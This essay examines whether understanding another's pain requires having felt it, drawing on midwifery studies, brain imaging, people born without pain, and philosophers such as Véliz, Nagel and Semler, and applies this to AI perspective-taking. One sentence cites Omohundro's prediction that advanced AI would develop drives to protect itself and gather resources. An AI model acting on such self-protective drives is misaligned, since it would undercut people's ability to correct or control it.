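# Understanding states one cannot share: the human evidence and what it implies for AI perspective-taking

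## What it means to understand another's state

People often have to judge states they have never been in. A state is a sensation, feeling or condition of life, such as pain, grief, seeing red or living with paralysis. Doctors treat illnesses they have not had, juries award damages for injuries they have not suffered, and almost everyone at some point consoles someone over a loss worse than any of their own. Working out how a situation looks and feels to someone else is called perspective-taking. Many people think it has a hard limit, the experience requirement, which holds that nobody can understand a state without having had it or something like it. Most of the evidence on this claim comes from medicine and psychology and concerns people. The claim now matters for machines too, because language models (AI systems that learn to predict text and that underlie today's chat assistants) answer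 people who write to them about their pain and grief.

Midwifery helps show what the claim means, because many midwives attend births for years without having given birth. *Midwife empathy and its association with the childbirth experience* (Jin, Wu and Li, 2022) surveyed 464 midwives in the Chinese province of Guangdong, of whom 198 had no children. Some women hold this against their carers. In *Mistreatment of women during childbirth and its influencing factors*, a qualitative study of public maternity hospitals in Tehran, a 38-year-old woman doubted that young staff without children understood the pain of childbirth. A resident doctor said that having given birth made her more patient with a labouring woman's groans than a single colleague would be.

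Whether they are right depends on what they mean by understanding, which covers at least five abilities.

### Five abilities

To *recognise* a state is to tell which state another person is in. A midwife with ten years on the labour ward and no children can usually tell pain from panic by a woman's face, voice and movements, although the midwives in *Midwives' care on a labour ward* admitted that women in intense pain were often difficult to read. This skill seems to come with practice, and it is hard to see why she would need to have given birth to acquire it.

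*Estimating* a state means judging how strong or how bad it is for the person in it. Someone can recognise labour pain and still misjudge its severity. In *Perceptions of labour* (Bradley, Brewin and Duncan, 1983), women rated their experience of childbirth and midwives rated the same women's experience. The midwives' ratings were more positive.

Our midwife is probably best at *explaining and predicting*, which means knowing what brings a state on, what will relieve it and what the person is likely to do next. This knowledge can be quite separate from feeling, even in the same person. *Insider knowledge as a double-edged sword* (Coulton Stoliar, Dahlen and Sheehan, 2022) reviews what midwives have reported about their own pregnancies and births. One midwife who had a small bleed at 17 weeks knew the ordinary reasons for it from her training but was still frightened.

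Another kind of understanding is *knowing what it is like*, or how a state feels from the inside. Several midwives in the same review were shocked by the pain of their own labours, after years of watching other women go through it. One of them wrote of the women she had cared for, "I knew nothing. I did not deserve their trust." She was surely too hard on herself, since she had known how to tell one stage of labour from another and what to do when it went wrong. She had not known how labour feels, and perhaps had also underestimated how bad it is, since a correct estimate might have left her less shocked. Her remark does not distinguish between the two. Of the review's 20 papers, 14 are personal accounts in professional journals, and a midwife whose labour went much as she expected has less reason to write one, so the accounts establish that the gap exists but not how common it is.

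The last of these is *concern*, being moved to help the other person or to avoid harming her. When the doctor in Tehran said that giving birth had made her more patient, she was talking about concern, and she may have known no more about labour pain than her single colleagues did. Concern and accuracy can each occur without the other. A midwife who underrates a woman's pain may still sit with her all night, while a torturer has to recognise and estimate pain rather well. In obedience experiments, many ordinary people kept inflicting what they took to be serious pain on an innocent stranger because someone in authority told them to.

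Psychologists usually make fewer distinctions. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) follows a common division into cognitive empathy (grasping how another person experiences their situation), affective empathy (feeling some of what they feel) and empathic concern. Cognitive empathy includes recognising, estimating and explaining a state, which deserve separate names because people can often do one without another. Affective empathy is not quite the same as knowing what a state is like. A mother may remember exactly how labour felt but feel none of it while watching someone else's, and a childless onlooker may be greatly distressed without any idea how labour feels.

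### Simulation and inference

There are two main accounts of how people understand another person's state. According to the simulation account, an observer does so by running a version of that state in herself. She sees someone's face contort, something like pain starts up in her own mind, and she attributes it to that person. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that we never learn through our senses what another man suffers, and that "it is by the imagination only that we can form any conception" of it. *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on empathy for pain, describes the modern form of the account, in which seeing or imagining someone in a state automatically activates a representation of that state in the observer.

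According to the inference account, the observer reasons from cues and general knowledge. For example, a woman's contractions are two minutes apart, she has stopped talking through them, and women at this stage mostly report severe pain, so she is probably in severe pain. None of these steps involves the observer feeling pain.

The accounts lead to different expectations about someone who has never had the state. If understanding works by simulation, the childless midwife has no labour pain of her own to draw on, so she has to use the nearest pain she has had, such as a kidney stone or a broken wrist, and her errors should lean towards it. Somebody who had never felt pain would have no substitute and should do badly at recognising and estimating it, which is why people born without pain are an important test. If understanding works by inference, the missing experience matters only where it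 leaves the observer short of cues or knowledge, and testimony, meaning what people say or write about their own states, should fill most of the gap. A childless midwife who has attended several hundred births should then judge another woman's labour pain better than a mother of one who has never seen anybody else's labour. On both accounts, the childless midwife still does not know what labour is like, because concluding that the pain is severe is different from feeling it.

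Simulation can also mislead people who *have* had the state. A woman who had a short, easy labour and judges other women's labours by her own will underestimate how hard most of them were.

Much of the evidence on this comes from brain scans, and it is less decisive than it first looked. Xiang and colleagues report that nearly all the imaging studies find the same two areas, the anterior insula and a part of the cingulate cortex, active both in people who are in pain and in people who watch someone else in pain. In one line of experiments, a placebo that dulled volunteers' own pain also dulled these areas' response to the pain of others, as one would expect if observers reuse their own pain system. Krishnan et al., in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, were not persuaded, because the two areas turn up in brain studies of almost everything,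 and looked instead for patterns of activity across the whole brain. Their 28 volunteers felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on a forearm or a foot, and in other trials looked at pictures of injured hands and feet while imagining the injuries happening to their own bodies. One pattern, which earlier work had tied to felt pain, distinguished the highest heat from the lowest in every volunteer but did not rise with the severity of the pictured injuries. Another pattern, strongest in regions used to think about other people's thoughts and intentions, followed the severity of the pictured injuries and barely responded to heat.

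These volunteers were told to simulate, yet the pattern of felt pain did not appear. This is strong evidence against the idea that seeing pain brings back the sensation. A defender of simulation can still make the weaker claim that the observer re-creates some of the unpleasantness but not the sensation, and the placebo results give that claim some support. The experiment cannot show whether the volunteers' own history of pain made a difference, since presumably all of them had felt pain before.

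People perhaps use both routes, depending on the information they have. In the studies that Xiang and colleagues compare, a picture of an injured body part engages areas that handle bodily sensation and movement, while an abstract signal that someone else is getting a shock engages areas for thinking about other minds. They also describe an experiment that casts doubt on the assumption that experience simply helps people simulate another's state. Half of the participants felt the painful stimulus before they saw pictures of it, and those participants showed less activity in the core areas for pain empathy and more in areas for memory and perspective-taking. They seem to have remembered the pain more than relived it.

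### Measuring understanding

Any claim that experienced people understand better, or that it makes no difference, rests on some way of scoring understanding. Researchers mostly use three.

Empathic accuracy is how closely an observer's account of a person's feelings matches the person's own account. Typically the person and the observer rate the person's feelings separately, and the researcher compares the ratings. Bradley and colleagues' comparison of midwives and mothers was a simple version. Empathic accuracy is the most direct of the measures, but the score depends a good deal on how it is computed. Suppose a woman rates the pain of three contractions at 4, 6 and 9 out of 10. One midwife rates them 2, 4 and 7, which correlates perfectly with the woman's ratings but is two points too low each time. Another midwife says 6 every time, so her ratings miss the changes entirely, but her average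 error is smaller, at about 1.7 points. Which midwife understands better depends on whether the job is to notice that the pain is getting worse or to decide on a dose.

The person's own report, which serves as the standard, can also change over time. Jin and colleagues cite a study of mothers' memory for labour pain in which a significant minority remembered it as more intense five years after the birth than two months after. An observer might agree with one of those reports and not the other. Empathic accuracy also doesn't measure how the observer reached her answer, whether by simulation, inference or a stereotype that happened to be right, or whether she cares.

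Sometimes there is no report to compare with, because the person is a newborn, is unconscious, or appears only as a hand in a photograph. Researchers then use agreement with other observers instead. But observers can all be wrong together. Had Bradley and colleagues checked the midwives only against one another, an overly positive view that they all shared would have passed for accuracy. An observer can also read the person correctly but score as wrong because the others disagree.

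Agreement of this kind and differences between observers are both easily mistaken for evidence about accuracy. Williams, Morris and colleagues (2012), in *What influences midwives in estimating labour pain?*, showed 66 midwives films of six women having contractions and asked them to estimate the greatest pain each woman had felt. Midwives who had given birth more often gave higher estimates, and those with more years in the job gave lower ones. These links do not show that mothers judge pain more accurately or that experienced midwives grow callous, because a higher estimate is better only if the woman's pain really was that high.

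Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure understanding, but also the least direct. Jin and colleagues used a standard one, the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, which has 20 items about perspective-taking, compassionate care and identifying with the patient. Of the midwives who had never given birth, 60% scored in the high band, compared with 65% of those who had given birth once and 77% of those who had done so twice. After adjustment for age, education, pay and other factors, having given birth once made no detectable difference, while having done so twice roughly doubled the odds of a high score. If a single labour were enough to give a midwife this understanding, one would expect the jump to come after the first birth. However, these scores reflect how midwives describe themselves. A midwife who has had two children may well believe she understands her patients, whether or not they would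 agree.

None of these measures shows whether someone knows what another person's state is like. Almost the only evidence for that is testimony from people who have been both in the state and outside it. Conduct, such as who gets pain relief and how soon, is better evidence of concern than any rating.

### Why the question arises for machines

The golden rule is to treat others as one would like to be treated, which requires imagining oneself in another's place and asking what one would want there. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019), a paper on AI systems that assist people, contains the familiar objection that the rule assumes other people are like oneself. For example, most of the midwives in Coulton Stoliar and colleagues' review wanted as little medical intervention as possible in their own births. A midwife with that preference who applies the rule literally will be slow to offer an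 epidural to a woman who badly wants one. The usual solution is to imagine being the other person, with her wishes and fears in place of one's own, which takes much more imagination.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), on the ethics of humanlike AI, lists human frailties that include bodily need, illness and injury, mortality and dependence on care. The childless midwife has all of these. She has been hurt and frightened and has depended on other people, so she has some experience to draw on when she imagines labour. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) treats AI systems as having no welfare-based needs. The paper stipulates this rather than establishing it, but if it is correct, a system that applied the golden rule literally would find no wants of its own when it imagined itself in the woman's situation. Under the repaired rule, it would have testimony and general knowledge,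 but no pain or fear of its own to add to them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz uses a similar idea to argue that algorithms cannot be moral agents.

Developers already ask for perspective-taking. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells the model to consider which response would be ideal "from the person's perspective". Tagesson and Stenseke, who are more open than most to the idea of artificial empathy, think that AI systems already have cognitive empathy to a degree, but they concede that a system that presumably feels nothing may be unable to share an experience.

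An AI does not seem to need feelings to have a moral motive. Erica Neely, a philosopher who contributed to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), points out that Kant's ethics applies to all rational beings and depends on rationality alone, so an AI could perhaps be a Kantian agent whether or not it can feel. But a Kantian machine on a labour ward would still have to find out that a woman was in pain, and roughly how much, before it could do its duty by her. Simulation and inference accounts give different answers about whether an agent that has never been hurt could find this out.

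## The argument that one must have felt a state to understand it

Suppose a machine on a labour ward finds out that a woman is in severe pain. According to Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, it still would not understand what that means, because it has never felt anything. Her title adapts the zombie from philosophy of mind, which behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, without ever feeling pity or guilt. Véliz regards algorithms as partial moral zombies because they already help decide who gets hired and who goes to jail, yet experience nothing. She asks whether moral zombies or algorithms could be moral agents, meaning that they act for moral reasons and answer to others for what they do.

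Véliz does not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To act for moral reasons, one must understand what one's actions do to others, including what it means to cause them pain.
2. To understand what it means to cause someone pain, one must know from experience what pain is like.
3. Algorithms feel nothing, so they do not know what pain is like.
4. Therefore algorithms do not understand what it means to cause pain, and cannot act for moral reasons.

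She gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping. In her view, the person's aching arms do not give the robot a reason to help but only trigger an instruction, because the robot has no idea how aching arms feel. Likewise, a zombie that has never felt pain may step off a woman's foot when she says that it hurts, but it is unclear whether the zombie does so for the reason she gave.

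Véliz also argues from motivation. She follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On her account, someone tempted to hurt another person imagines the result, remembers what pain is like, flinches and holds back. A being that feels nothing does not flinch, and its "values" are at most a list of weighted items. The numbered argument is about knowing what a state is like, whereas this one is about concern. A machine might conceivably have such knowledge without concern, or the reverse.

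Véliz requires less shared experience than some patients do. She says that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, and that it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, although a closer experience usually narrows the gap.

### Véliz's replies to three objections

A functionalist would say that behaving like a moral agent is all there is to being one. Véliz doubts that algorithms will ever behave quite as people do, because morality does not reduce to rules. A programmer might tell a system never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and the system would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the system will get some other unforeseen case wrong. Her second reply, which she thinks more important, is that locking a robot in a cell would punish nobody, and if people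 blame algorithms, those who design and use them will escape blame.

The reply about rules suits programs that follow written instructions, but it fits language models less well, since developers mostly train them on examples. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, adds that if rules are the problem, the cause is how people program machines, not whether the machines feel. The reply about blame is sensible policy, but a functionalist could accept all of it and still think that some future algorithm understood what it was doing.

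Another objection is that if advanced AI systems will acquire "basic drives" to protect themselves and gather resources, as Steve Omohundro predicts, they might also be able to have moral motives. Véliz answers that "drive" is a figure of speech here, because a system does not feel a programmed goal as a person feels hunger, and an agent responds to reasons only if it can feel their pull. Semler denies that wanting has to involve feeling. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard usually feels nothing in particular, yet the want explains why she reaches for it. Véliz could say that the teacher wants the marker for the sake of something she does have feelings about. Semler answers that even a further aim, such as sharing her knowledge, need not feel like anything, but this is less obvious than the claim about the marker.

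To the suggestion that algorithms are just not clever enough yet, Véliz replies that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off, and that psychopaths show people can be intelligent without being moral. They can report what other people think is right and wrong, but they feel no guilt. Psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, however, so she says that this capacity is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. She also cites research in which the psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous. This is weak support for her second premise, because presumably everyone in the research felt some pain, and another trait, such as low fear, could have caused both the tolerance and the callousness. Semler suggests that psychopaths may understand morality perfectly well and not care about it.

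Véliz also says that one can only programme an algorithm, never persuade it. That was a fair description of the systems she had in mind, which sorted job applicants or found customers for worthless colleges. But chat assistants now change their answers when a user gives them a reason. To keep her claim, Véliz would have to say that they respond to the words without grasping the reason, which depends on premise 2.

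### A nervous system as well as feeling

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, quotes that premise with approval and adds a further requirement. He argues that people are fit to develop ethics because they have a central nervous system, which connects the mind to the body and the body to the world. When a person is afraid, her heart speeds up, her pupils widen and blood moves to her muscles, and Stewart thinks no software can have this experience. He also thinks that a nervous system has to grow and cannot be manufactured or simulated, so even a conscious AI would be less fit than people to develop ethics.

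He defines consciousness as self-awareness together with the ability to plan, regret and learn, so he can consistently say that a machine might be conscious and feel nothing. But he does not show that only a grown nervous system can produce feeling. He points out how hard it would be to copy a human body molecule by molecule, and estimates that repeating its evolution would take a computer at least as large as the solar system. These are reasons to think a perfect copy is out of reach, but nobody knows how much of the detail a feeling needs.

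Stewart does not think that recognising a state requires feeling, since he expects that AI systems will one day read in a friend's eyes the grief that the friend is trying to hide. He objects that kindness without feeling is unreliable, because a machine that is kind as a strategy can drop the strategy in an instant. This claim is about concern rather than understanding. It may be true, but the capacity to feel did not stop volunteers in the obedience experiments from continuing to give what they believed were painful shocks.

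### The bat, the colour scientist and the missing shade of blue

Premise 3 assumes that only experience can teach what a state is like, and Véliz does not defend this at length. The best-known case for it is Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Most bats find their way by sonar. A person can imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this only tells her what it would be like for her to behave like a bat. Her imagination can draw only on her own experience, and nothing in human experience resembles sonar. Nagel thinks that similar gaps separate people. He cannot know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth, and presumably that person cannot know what his is like. In his view, to grasp what another's experience is like, one must be "sufficiently similar" to take up the other's point of view.

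Nagel treats the ability to understand another's experience as a matter of degree. He notes in a footnote that some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. He also assumes that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger. That is surely enough to see that it is wrong to set fire to a bat, so the gap he describes does not by itself block moral understanding.

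In Frank Jackson's thought experiment from the 1980s, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns something. Jackson used this to argue that physical facts are not all the facts there are, but Mary is also an ideal example of understanding by inference. Before leaving the room, she could look at a scan of a man's brain and say that he was seeing red, how vivid the red was to him and what he was likely to do at a traffic light. She could recognise, estimate and explain the state better than anyone alive, lacking only the knowledge of what it is like.

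David Lewis, building on an idea of Laurence Nemirow's, replied that seeing the tomato gives Mary the ability to imagine red, remember it and pick it out by sight, but teaches her no new fact. If he is right, someone who has never been in pain lacks no information about people who are, only the ability to picture what they feel. A defender of premise 2 would then have to say that understanding what it means to hurt someone is partly the ability to picture the hurt. That seems too strong, since a surgeon with a poor imagination may understand perfectly well what an operation without anaesthetic would do to a patient. But Lewis's view also has a difficulty, because someone who feels pain for the first time seems to learn something she could put into words, such as why other people go to such lengths to avoid it.

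Hume thought that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, so nobody can form the idea of a colour she has never seen. He allowed one exception. If someone has seen every shade of blue but one and looks at the others arranged from darkest to lightest, Hume believed that she will notice a gap and can fill it from her own imagination. He considered the case too unusual to justify changing the rule, but similar cases may be common when people try to understand each other's states. A woman who has had a broken wrist and a kidney stone has two points on a scale of pain, and labour may lie between them or a little beyond. But this works only where the missing state lies on a scale with states that the observer has had. Someone blind from birth has seen no shades of blue from which to imagine another.

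### Whether it is enough to know how bad a state is

Even if only experience can teach what pain is like, moral understanding may not require that knowledge. Semler imagines a being that knows everything about pain except how it feels. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It could explain in its own words why a particular act was cruel and apply the explanation to a new case. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its duty and do it.

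Semler also argues that people's own experience matters less than they suppose when they judge others. If someone tells a friend with depression that she understands because she has been sad, the friend has grounds for complaint. A man who says he cannot understand what women face at work because he is not a woman excuses himself too easily. People have no idea what it is like to be an octopus, yet they can see why it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who writes in a discussion of oppression that what really matters is "that (and perhaps how much) someone was hurt". If so, morality would require the ability to estimate how much someone is hurt, and knowing what the state is like would be an extra.

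A defender of Véliz would point out that everybody in these examples has felt something bad. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could exist is partly speculative. But Semler puts the burden of proof on the other side, asking why a little experience of pain should make it possible to understand all of morality when merely knowing that pain is bad does not.

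Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, suggests an answer. He argues against theories on which all of a person's reasons for action depend on what she is already motivated to do, and models his argument on Mary. He claims that an agent who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, or knowledge of what there is reason to do or avoid. If so, someone who has only read about pain knows that others call it bad, much as a person with no sense of smell can know that the drains stink, but she has not found out for herself that it is bad.

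Whether this rescues premise 2 depends on how much one can learn about badness second-hand, which seems to be a lot. A juror who has never had a serious burn can learn from burned patients what they would have given to avoid it, and can set the damages accordingly. Second-hand knowledge should fall short where there is little testimony, as with newborn babies, animals or the side effects of a new drug. In those cases a person who has felt pain can at least start from her own, though Nagel's bat example suggests that this may not get her far. A being that had never felt anything could only extrapolate from other people's reports. So if Véliz is right, the missing understanding should show mainly in unfamiliar cases. If it never showed, she could still say that it matters for praise and blame, but it would not affect how anyone was treated.

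### Companies as moral agents without feelings

Some philosophers deny that moral agency depends on feeling, and their main example is groups. People blame companies for pollution and states for wars. A company can have beliefs and plans, and it can change them for good reasons. A university department can want to attract good researchers even if several of its members would rather not. None of this requires the group itself to have feelings. If companies are moral agents without feelings, then an algorithm whose behaviour makes sense in terms of beliefs, plans and reasons might be one too.

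Semler would welcome the conclusion but does not rely on the example, because companies contain people who have feelings. That caution seems right, especially for understanding. When a hospital changes its rules after complaints about untreated pain, the managers who read the complaints have all been in pain. The example may show that an agent can act morally without having felt anything, but it does not show that anyone could understand pain if nobody involved had ever felt it. Language models are an intermediate case, since they feel nothing, as far as anyone knows, but learn from text by people who do.

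Companies may also not be agents in the full sense. *Zombies Incorporated* starts from the premise that people owe ordinary agents a certain kind of moral concern. If companies were agents of the same sort, people would owe them that concern too, which sounds absurd. One can conclude that companies are not such agents, or allow, as Semler does, that there may be moral agents to whom nobody owes any concern.

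### Three strengths of the experience requirement

The claim that one must have felt a state to understand it can mean having felt that very state, a state of the same kind, or any good or bad feeling at all. Véliz, Nagel and the woman in Tehran who doubted that childless staff understood childbirth defend different versions of this claim.

The woman in Tehran required experience of *this very state*. Taken literally, that requirement is too strict, because no two people ever have exactly the same experience and, as Semler notes, people would then understand very little. A sensible version would treat labour pain, for example, as a single state. That version would be in doubt if people who had never been in labour could estimate a woman's pain as accurately as mothers did, when both groups had equal practice and were judged against the woman's own report. Whether they also knew what labour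 was like is a separate question, which only women who had imagined labour beforehand and then gone through it could answer.

Nagel's "sufficiently similar" suggests that one must have felt a state of the same kind, and Hume's missing shade shows how having felt such a state might help. A childless midwife who has broken her wrist meets this requirement for understanding labour pain. Someone who has never felt pain does not, nor does a person blind from birth who wants to understand colour. Evidence against the requirement would be a person who has never felt any state of the relevant kind but still ranks other people's states correctly and predicts what they will do, including in cases that nobody has described to her. Researchers would have to decide in advance which states belong to the kind. A woman who has never felt a cut or a burn has probably known grief and exhaustion, and if defenders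 of the requirement could count these as pain after seeing the results, no result could count against it.

Véliz's argument requires only that one has felt something good or bad. A counterexample would be a being that understood other people's pain without ever having felt anything good or bad. It is doubtful that any human being qualifies. A machine might, but people would disagree about what it showed. Someone sure that the machine felt nothing would conclude that understanding does not require feeling, while someone sure that understanding requires feeling would conclude that the machine had feelings.

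### Tasks that people fail when they lack a feeling

Novelli reasons in the second way in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*. He wants to know when an AI has feelings, because on many moral theories it would then matter morally for its own sake. He proposes finding a task that people fail when they lack a particular feeling, and treating a machine's reliable success at that task as evidence that it has the feeling. He expects success to go with the feeling because evolution would probably have dropped the feeling if something needing fewer resources could do the same job. Even if the feeling is only a by-product of whatever does the job, it would still be present whenever the job gets done.

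Novelli's example is psychopathy. Psychopaths react much less than other people to the threat of an electric shock, and many have abnormal activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and emotional learning. They also misuse moral words. The psychologist Robert Hare recorded one who spoke tenderly of his overworked mother and then looked forward to partying with the money he had stolen from her. Another thought that his murder victim had benefited by learning a hard lesson about life. Novelli infers that people need the feelings that go with moral words to use the words properly. He then looks at a conversation with a Google chat program, which answered "the fact that you have a child" when the user asked what was immoral.

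That program failed, but its successors would pass a test of moral vocabulary. Semler accepts that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, without claiming that they really possess those concepts. Either these systems have moral feelings or, more likely, the test does not work on them. The second is more likely because the evidence from psychopaths shows what *people* cannot do without a feeling, and we can infer little from it about a system that learned the task another way. Novelli considers a program that passes by looking up stored replies. He cites Stuart Shieber's calculation that a table of replies filling all the storage in the universe would last for about 37 seconds of conversation. This rules out the table but not a language model, which can produce replies that nobody stored.

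Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a machine has feelings. If a machine with feelings would pass the test 90% of the time and a machine without them only 10%, a pass should raise her estimate to about 32%. But a machine that has read millions of conversations about guilt and remorse might pass 80% of the time without feeling anything, and then a pass should leave her estimate below 6%. The test is therefore useful only if machines without the feeling usually fail it, and studies of psychopaths cannot measure how often they would.

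A better task would have an answer that the machine could not learn from testimony. Novelli mentions experiments in which babies as young as three months preferred well-behaved puppets to badly behaved ones, and suggests that something similar might suit robots, since it needs no language. People who lack the feeling would also have to fail the task because they lack it, and not because of something else that comes with lacking it. Psychopathy is a poor guide here. Novelli reports that psychopaths who hold down careers and stay out of prison have the charm and self-importance usual in psychopaths but a normally working amygdala, and Semler notes that psychopaths often also have trouble governing themselves rationally. To find such a task for pain, one would start with people who have never felt it and see which judgements about other people's pain they get wrong.

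## How people born without pain judge the pain of others

A few people have never felt pain from an injury. Like Jackson's Mary, they have had ample opportunity to learn about a state they have never been in, because they grow up among people who wince, complain and warn them about the stove. If understanding a state requires having had it, these people should misjudge the pain of others, and their mistakes should suggest what everyone else gains from having been hurt.

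### Growing up without pain

Pain from an injury normally begins in thin nerve fibres that end in the skin and organs and respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. In congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, these fibres are missing or do not work from birth. *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold* (Cascella, Muzio and colleagues, 2022) traces the condition to mutations in several genes. Some mutations stop nerve cells from responding to a growth factor they need, so the cells die during development. Others leave the fibres in place but stop them from signalling. The gene SCN9A, for example, encodes a channel that lets sodium into the cell, and pain fibres cannot signal without this channel. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006) reports that cells given patients' versions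 of the gene in a dish produced no more current than background. The nerves of smell use the same channel, so people with these SCN9A mutations also have a poor sense of smell.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but a drink can burn their tongue without their noticing (MedlinePlus, *Congenital insensitivity to pain*). Young children with the condition bite their own mouths and fingers. Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin (2003), in *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, note that patients often die in childhood because they miss injuries and illnesses. In an interview in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man named Paul, who has never felt pain, describes breaking his own fingers as a boy because his parents would not give him crisps before dinner. He says he has trouble showing empathy to people in pain, and that "It is hard understanding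 pain when you don't feel it yourself."

Doctors distinguish insensitivity from indifference to pain. Pain has a sensory side (where it is, how strong it is, whether it burns or stabs) and an emotional side (how unpleasant it is and how much the person wants it to stop). Patients with missing pain fibres lose both. Someone with indifference to pain feels a pinprick but does not mind it. Nagasako and colleagues describe a five-year-old girl with apparently normal nerves who grimaced and pulled away from a pinprick or hot water, but ignored either one if it continued or was repeated. Such cases are few, and they are uncertain because better microscopes have revealed nerve damage in patients whom doctors would once have called indifferent.

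Insensitivity is also incomplete in some people. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* lists one family whose members are insensitive to some kinds of pain but feel lower back pain, headaches and the pain of childbirth. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain*, describe a woman with the sodium-channel form who developed signs of nerve pain after breaking her pelvis. Their revised report discusses at greater length what "pain" means when such a patient uses the word, a reasonable question because she had learned it from people describing something she had not felt. *Tension-type headache as the unique pain experience of a patient* concerns a 32-year-old woman who had hurt herself many times in childhood without pain. Her only physical pain was a headache shortly after her brother's sudden death. She closely resembles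 the agent Kahane imagined, who feels pain for the first time.

Her case also shows that someone can lack pain and still grieve. Grief and fear do not start in the thin fibres of the skin, and the fault in these patients is mostly in the nerves outside the brain. One form of the condition, however, usually brings intellectual disability, and some forms damage the nerves that control sweating, tears or blood pressure. The bodily side of fear, which is central for Stewart, may therefore be weaker in some patients. But people with congenital insensitivity are very different from moral zombies. They meet Véliz's version of the experience requirement, so studying them can test only the stricter claim that one must have felt a state *of the same kind*.

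### Descriptions, faces and filmed injuries

The main test is Danziger, Prkachin and Willer's *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), which compared 12 patients born without pain with a large group of people who feel pain normally. According to Neurocritic's blog post on the study, *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the researchers confirmed the patients' insensitivity by pricking, pressing and pinching them and applying temperatures of 0 and 50°C to their limbs and face. None of the patients showed discomfort, grimaced or pulled away. Krishnan et al.'s ordinary volunteers felt pain at slightly below 50°C.

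The participants first read about situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or being bitten by a mosquito, and rated how much each would hurt other people on a scale from 1 to 10. The patients' ratings did not differ from the controls' ratings. This task mainly measures *explaining and predicting*, because the answers depend on knowing what causes pain and which causes are worse. The participants also had to estimate how much each situation would hurt, but a person can do that by remembering what others have said.

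Another task measured how readily participants saw pain in photographs or films of faces with different expressions. Patients saw it about as readily as controls. This is *recognising* a state, although readiness is not quite the same as accuracy, since someone who saw pain in every face would score high on readiness but often be wrong.

The patients had more trouble with video clips from a website called Stupidvideos.com, in which a skateboarder fell on his back, a boxer badly twisted his ankle, a woman fell forward on a treadmill and a gymnast dropped from the horizontal bar. The clips left out the victims' faces and cries, so participants had to *estimate* the pain from the accident alone. The patients' ratings were lower than the controls' and varied more from person to person. The patients also found the clips less unpleasant to watch. That last result is the closest the study came to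 measuring *concern*, but it is a weak measure, because a paramedic who watches an accident calmly may do more for the victim than a bystander who cannot look. No task measured *knowing what it is like*, and it is hard to see how one could have, since the patients had no pain of their own for comparison.

The two results in which patients matched controls deserve some caution, because 12 patients is a very small sample. If people's average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study with 12 patients would miss a true one-point gap between patients and controls more than a third of the time, however many controls it had. So the patients may have been slightly worse at judging written situations and faces too. But the same 12 people did differ from controls on the clips, which suggests that they found this task harder.

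### Why the clips were harder

On the inference account, the explanation is simple. Everyone learns to read faces, and there is plenty of testimony about the kind of event described by a phrase such as "tooth drilled without a painkiller". But there is no testimony about a particular fall from a particular height, with the ankle at an odd angle. The viewer has to work out how much it hurt from the mechanics, which most people have learned to do from hundreds of bumps and scrapes of their own. So the patients went wrong mainly where the case was unfamiliar, as one would expect on Véliz's view.

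The patients' own histories may also have misled them. Someone who has broken a bone and walked home on it has learned that falls do not hurt. If she judges the gymnast's pain by what the same fall would do to her, she will rate it too low, just as a woman who had an easy labour underrates the pain of other women's labours. The patients' ratings were both scattered, as a lack of information should make them, and low, as judging others by oneself should make them. On this reading, some of the error came from patients simulating other people's pain in the usual way but basing the simulation on their own bodies, which do not feel pain.

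"Too low" here means lower than the controls' ratings, because nobody asked the people in the clips how much pain they felt. This matters because people who have felt pain can also underestimate it in others. *Empathie et douleur* (Danziger, 2013), a lecture on how carers perceive pain, reports that patients in one emergency department rated their pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average, while the nurses about to treat them rated it at 4.2. Among 738 patients who saw a general practitioner about pain, the doctor's estimate was more than 20 points below the patient's, on a 100-point scale, in 37% of cases. Presumably nearly all of these nurses and doctors had felt pain. If the controls also rated the clips too low, the ratings by people born without pain were further from the truth than the comparison suggests. But the clips came from a comic website, so the people in them may well have been unhurt,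 in which case the controls could have rated the clips too high.

Scores on a questionnaire about emotional empathy, meaning how strongly a person tends to feel what others feel, also largely accounted for differences among the patients. As a group, patients scored no differently from controls, but patients with higher scores saw more pain in the faces and gave the clips higher pain ratings. Danziger reports that the least empathic patients greatly underestimated the pain in the clips, while the most empathic ones estimated it correctly. Among the controls, empathy scores and pain ratings were unrelated.

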